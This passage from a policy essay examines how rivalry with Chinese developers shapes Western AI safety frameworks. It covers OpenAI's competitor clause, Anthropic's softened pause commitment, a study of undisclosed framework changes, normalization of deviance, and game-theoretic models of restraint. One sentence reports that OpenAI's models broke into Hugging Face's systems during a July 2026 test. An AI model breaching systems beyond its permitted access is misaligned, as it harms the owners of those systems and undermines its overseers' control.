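Buyers also need to know which model a product uses before they can ask for its developer's safety results. Cursor's customers had no reason to ask for Moonshot's until an outsider identified the model beneath Composer 2. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies taking on the risks of Chinese models unwittingly, including through open-source software that relies on them. A bill of materials would help buyers identify the underlying model, whatever the chairmen's reasons for proposing it.

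European law gives some buyers a stronger reason to ask about a model's abilities and limits, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model may need this information to meet its own duties under the AI Act. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a signatory must normally supply it within 14 days of a request. DeepSeek's promised model cards would include much of the same information, such as architecture, licence, intended uses, known limits and training data. The cards could therefore help DeepSeek keep European business customers even if none of them reads the summary of its biological tests.

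Chinese developers may soon have more to gain from foreign buyers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These users can ask for test results before they sign, which they could not do if they simply downloaded a free model.

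## Does rivalry also weaken the norms?

Competition can spread a safety practice, but it can also give each developer a reason to do less. OpenAI added one such reason to its rules in April 2025.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It makes an exception if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, and it sets three further conditions:

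- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than DeepSeek's tiers, which loosen automatically when a rival publishes a stronger model. But OpenAI can easily meet the third condition if the other developer has published weights. Users can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, so almost any filter on a hosted service is more protective. The first condition is then the main constraint, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

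A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce this step separately, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary.

OpenAI announced its competitor clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but Google DeepMind had already written in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by an Anthropic insider, notes that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The companies do read each other's frameworks. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a parallel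 for its safety reports and Meta's as a source for its criteria for choosing risks, but it doesn't credit anyone for the competitor clause.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development of a model if the protections it required were not ready, whatever competitors did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's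 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some situations. Its policy lists the first three situations below, and the fourth follows from what the policy omits.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay a model? |
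|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection | Yes |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
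| Close competitors with weak safeguards, or too little evidence to tell | None specific to this situation | No commitment |

Rivalry is most likely to produce the fourth situation. In that situation, Anthropic keeps some duties, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publishing regular risk reports. Pausing used to be a duty too, but is now optional. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The appendix on competitors was still in Anthropic's July 2026 edition.

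In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In the threshold model, one committed developer's withdrawal could lead others to withdraw too. That has not happened so far, since DeepSeek adopted its first policy nine months later. But DeepSeek's reported terms concern releases, so they don't replace a promise to stop training.

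### Changes that developers did not announce

Anthropic explained its main change at length. Developers also make many smaller changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many of these a reader could learn about from the developer's own account. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one, none of them Chinese, and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the developer.

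For four of the pairs, all from xAI, the developer published no account of its changes. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment or group of commitments changed, and in what direction | 140 | 36% |
| The general subject, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

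Zhu's headline figure of 64% for undisclosed changes combines the last two rows. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes fully, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at a model that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x". It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's February revision contained 86 material changes, and the company's account of the revision left out 27 of them completely. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. But Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, and Meta's 2026 revision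 added 57.

Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The second coders mostly agreed with Zhu on the direction of change, but agreed less on whether a developer had announced it fully or only in part. The count also gives a dropped example the same weight as a dropped promise.

Zhu also did not try to establish why developers weakened their commitments. Rivalry is one possible reason, but developers may also change commitments that turn out to work badly. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. By Zhu's method this would presumably count as a weakening, although it may have improved the testing.

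California requires developers to justify material changes, and the European code requires a changelog. Zhu points out that a developer can meet either requirement without listing every change, and proposes a duty to list them all. A marked-up copy would fulfill that duty. For one Anthropic revision, such a copy showed all five material changes, while the accompanying summaries omitted two. Such omissions could also affect how norms spread, because a foreign developer that relied on announcements would hear more reliably about what its Western peers had strengthened than about what they had weakened.

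### Normalization of deviance

Safety standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a breach of safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are drifting in the same way. It identifies four mechanisms of this drift in three past disasters.

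| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | Suggested parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA, behind schedule, expected engineers to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch | Commercial and US-China rivalry puts the burden of proof on those who want to delay |
| False assurance | Shuttles with damaged seals kept returning safely | Developers take good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
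| Structural secrecy | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled faults informally, so warnings did not reach people who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Weak oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety certification for the regulator | Developers define, run and enforce their own evaluations |

A run of safe releases can give false assurance. If each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, ten releases in a row would still pass safely about 90% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, they would pass safely 99% of the time. Ten safe releases therefore barely help to distinguish the two risks, even though one is ten times the other.

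The evidence that AI companies are following this path is thinner. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in five industries, from oil to healthcare. For AI, they rely largely on other researchers' analyses, the public resignations of safety staff and a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

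Zhu found that changelogs omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Structural secrecy would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not this difference, which Zhu thinks decoupling explains better. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their competitor clauses openly and gave reasons for them, so neither theory is needed to explain the clauses.

### Two games between rivals

Whether information about a rival would make a developer more careful depends on what the developer wants. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a powerful new model. Each can restrain itself by finishing its tests before releasing the model, or release it at once. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the American developer and the second is its value to the Chinese developer.

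In an *assurance game*, both developers would most like to be careful together, but neither wants to be careful alone.

| | Chinese developer restrains | Chinese developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **American developer releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the American developer knows its rival will restrain itself, it does better to do the same, because restraint is then worth 4 and release 3. If it knows the rival will release, it should release too. When it is unsure, restraint is the better choice only if it thinks the chance that the rival will restrain itself is above two in three. If it puts that chance at 50%, restraint is worth 2 on average and release 2.5. If a trustworthy audit raised the estimate to 80%, restraint would be worth 3.2 and release 2.8, so the developer would wait.

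In a *prisoner's dilemma*, releasing pays whatever the rival does.

| | Chinese developer restrains | Chinese developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **American developer releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would be better off if both waited, but each gains 1 by releasing, whether the other waits or not. An audit showing that the rival is waiting doesn't change this unless violations are also penalized. Any certain penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice, and if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2. Repetition can also help. If each developer would respond to a release by never restraining itself again, restraint is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Repetition helps less with open weights, because a single dangerous release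 may do lasting harm.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes sense in an assurance game, but only if those competitors can prove they are careful. Anyone can see when a developer publishes weights, but it is much harder to see whether the developer tested them properly or what it is training in private. An agreement on releases would therefore be easier to check than an agreement to pause training.

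The number of developers also matters, because even an industry of mostly careful companies might not reassure the American developer. Suppose ten Chinese developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60%, which is below the two-in-three chance the American developer needs.

### Can the West slow down alone?

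On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

On 6 December Amodei added that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but said "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei thought a pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He considered a general slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would adopt controls, including export measures that constrain China, and China would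 limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

Some Western critics objected even to a slowdown. Leavy (2026) titled his piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not show how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

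Chinese critics reply that the argument serves American companies. In the Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, says the September appeal is an attempt by the front-runners to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and tests more easily than newcomers. The newspaper also notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Some Americans share this suspicion. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

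Amodei's argument could be right even if it is self-interested, but his terms give Chinese developers a good reason to refuse. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and argued that democracies must stay ahead. In the assurance game, both sides give up something similar, whereas under his terms Chinese developers would slow down while they were behind and then stay behind. A Chinese developer that sincerely wanted mutual restraint could still reject that offer.

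刘 reported two training delays, a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic's postponement from November to January. These delays partly test whether the West can slow down alone. At the end of November, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors. Neither company is reported to have made these steps conditional on China, so short delays are possible without a Chinese promise.

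Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a two-month American delay would leave a lead of about five months, while a one-year pause would put the Americans about five months behind. The real lead may be larger, because these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Amodei's position is consistent with these figures, since he opposes a unilateral pause while his own company slows down.

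The delays also weaken the Chinese criticism. Anthropic had not slowed its work in September, but by the end of November it had postponed a major training run. It announced the 14-day wait eleven days after its shares began trading, so the announcement could not have helped sell them. Outsiders still cannot check what either company is training, and they cannot rule out that a shortage of computers contributed to the delays.

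### The pull towards open weights

Chinese competition also affects how Western companies release their models. Developers have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series, according to the Global Times. A Western company that wants developers to build on its model has to compete with alternatives they can download and modify for free. The company with the best model can still charge for access, but a company further behind has more reason to publish its weights.

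Amazon did so on 1 December 2026 with its Ergo model, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese models. Like many Chinese developers, Amazon is thus competing with a model that customers can run themselves. It also has a reason unrelated to China, because it rents out the computers on which many customers would run such a model.

The argument against this trend is that developers give up most of their safeguards when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI's framework lists three defences against malicious users: the model's own refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Only the refusals come with downloaded weights. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment, even if it has already assessed the model.

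DeepSeek argues that openness also increases transparency and strengthens society's defences. Published weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, which is close to the independent evaluation Barkett and colleagues want. A hospital or a small software company can also use an open model to check its own systems for flaws without sending its data to anyone.

Defenders need wide access to benefit, but much of the outside scrutiny can happen without it. A developer can give vetted researchers the weights first and publish them later, as Tse and colleagues recommend for riskier models. The developer can then fix a serious problem the researchers find before the weights are public. After publication, it can still release a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one.
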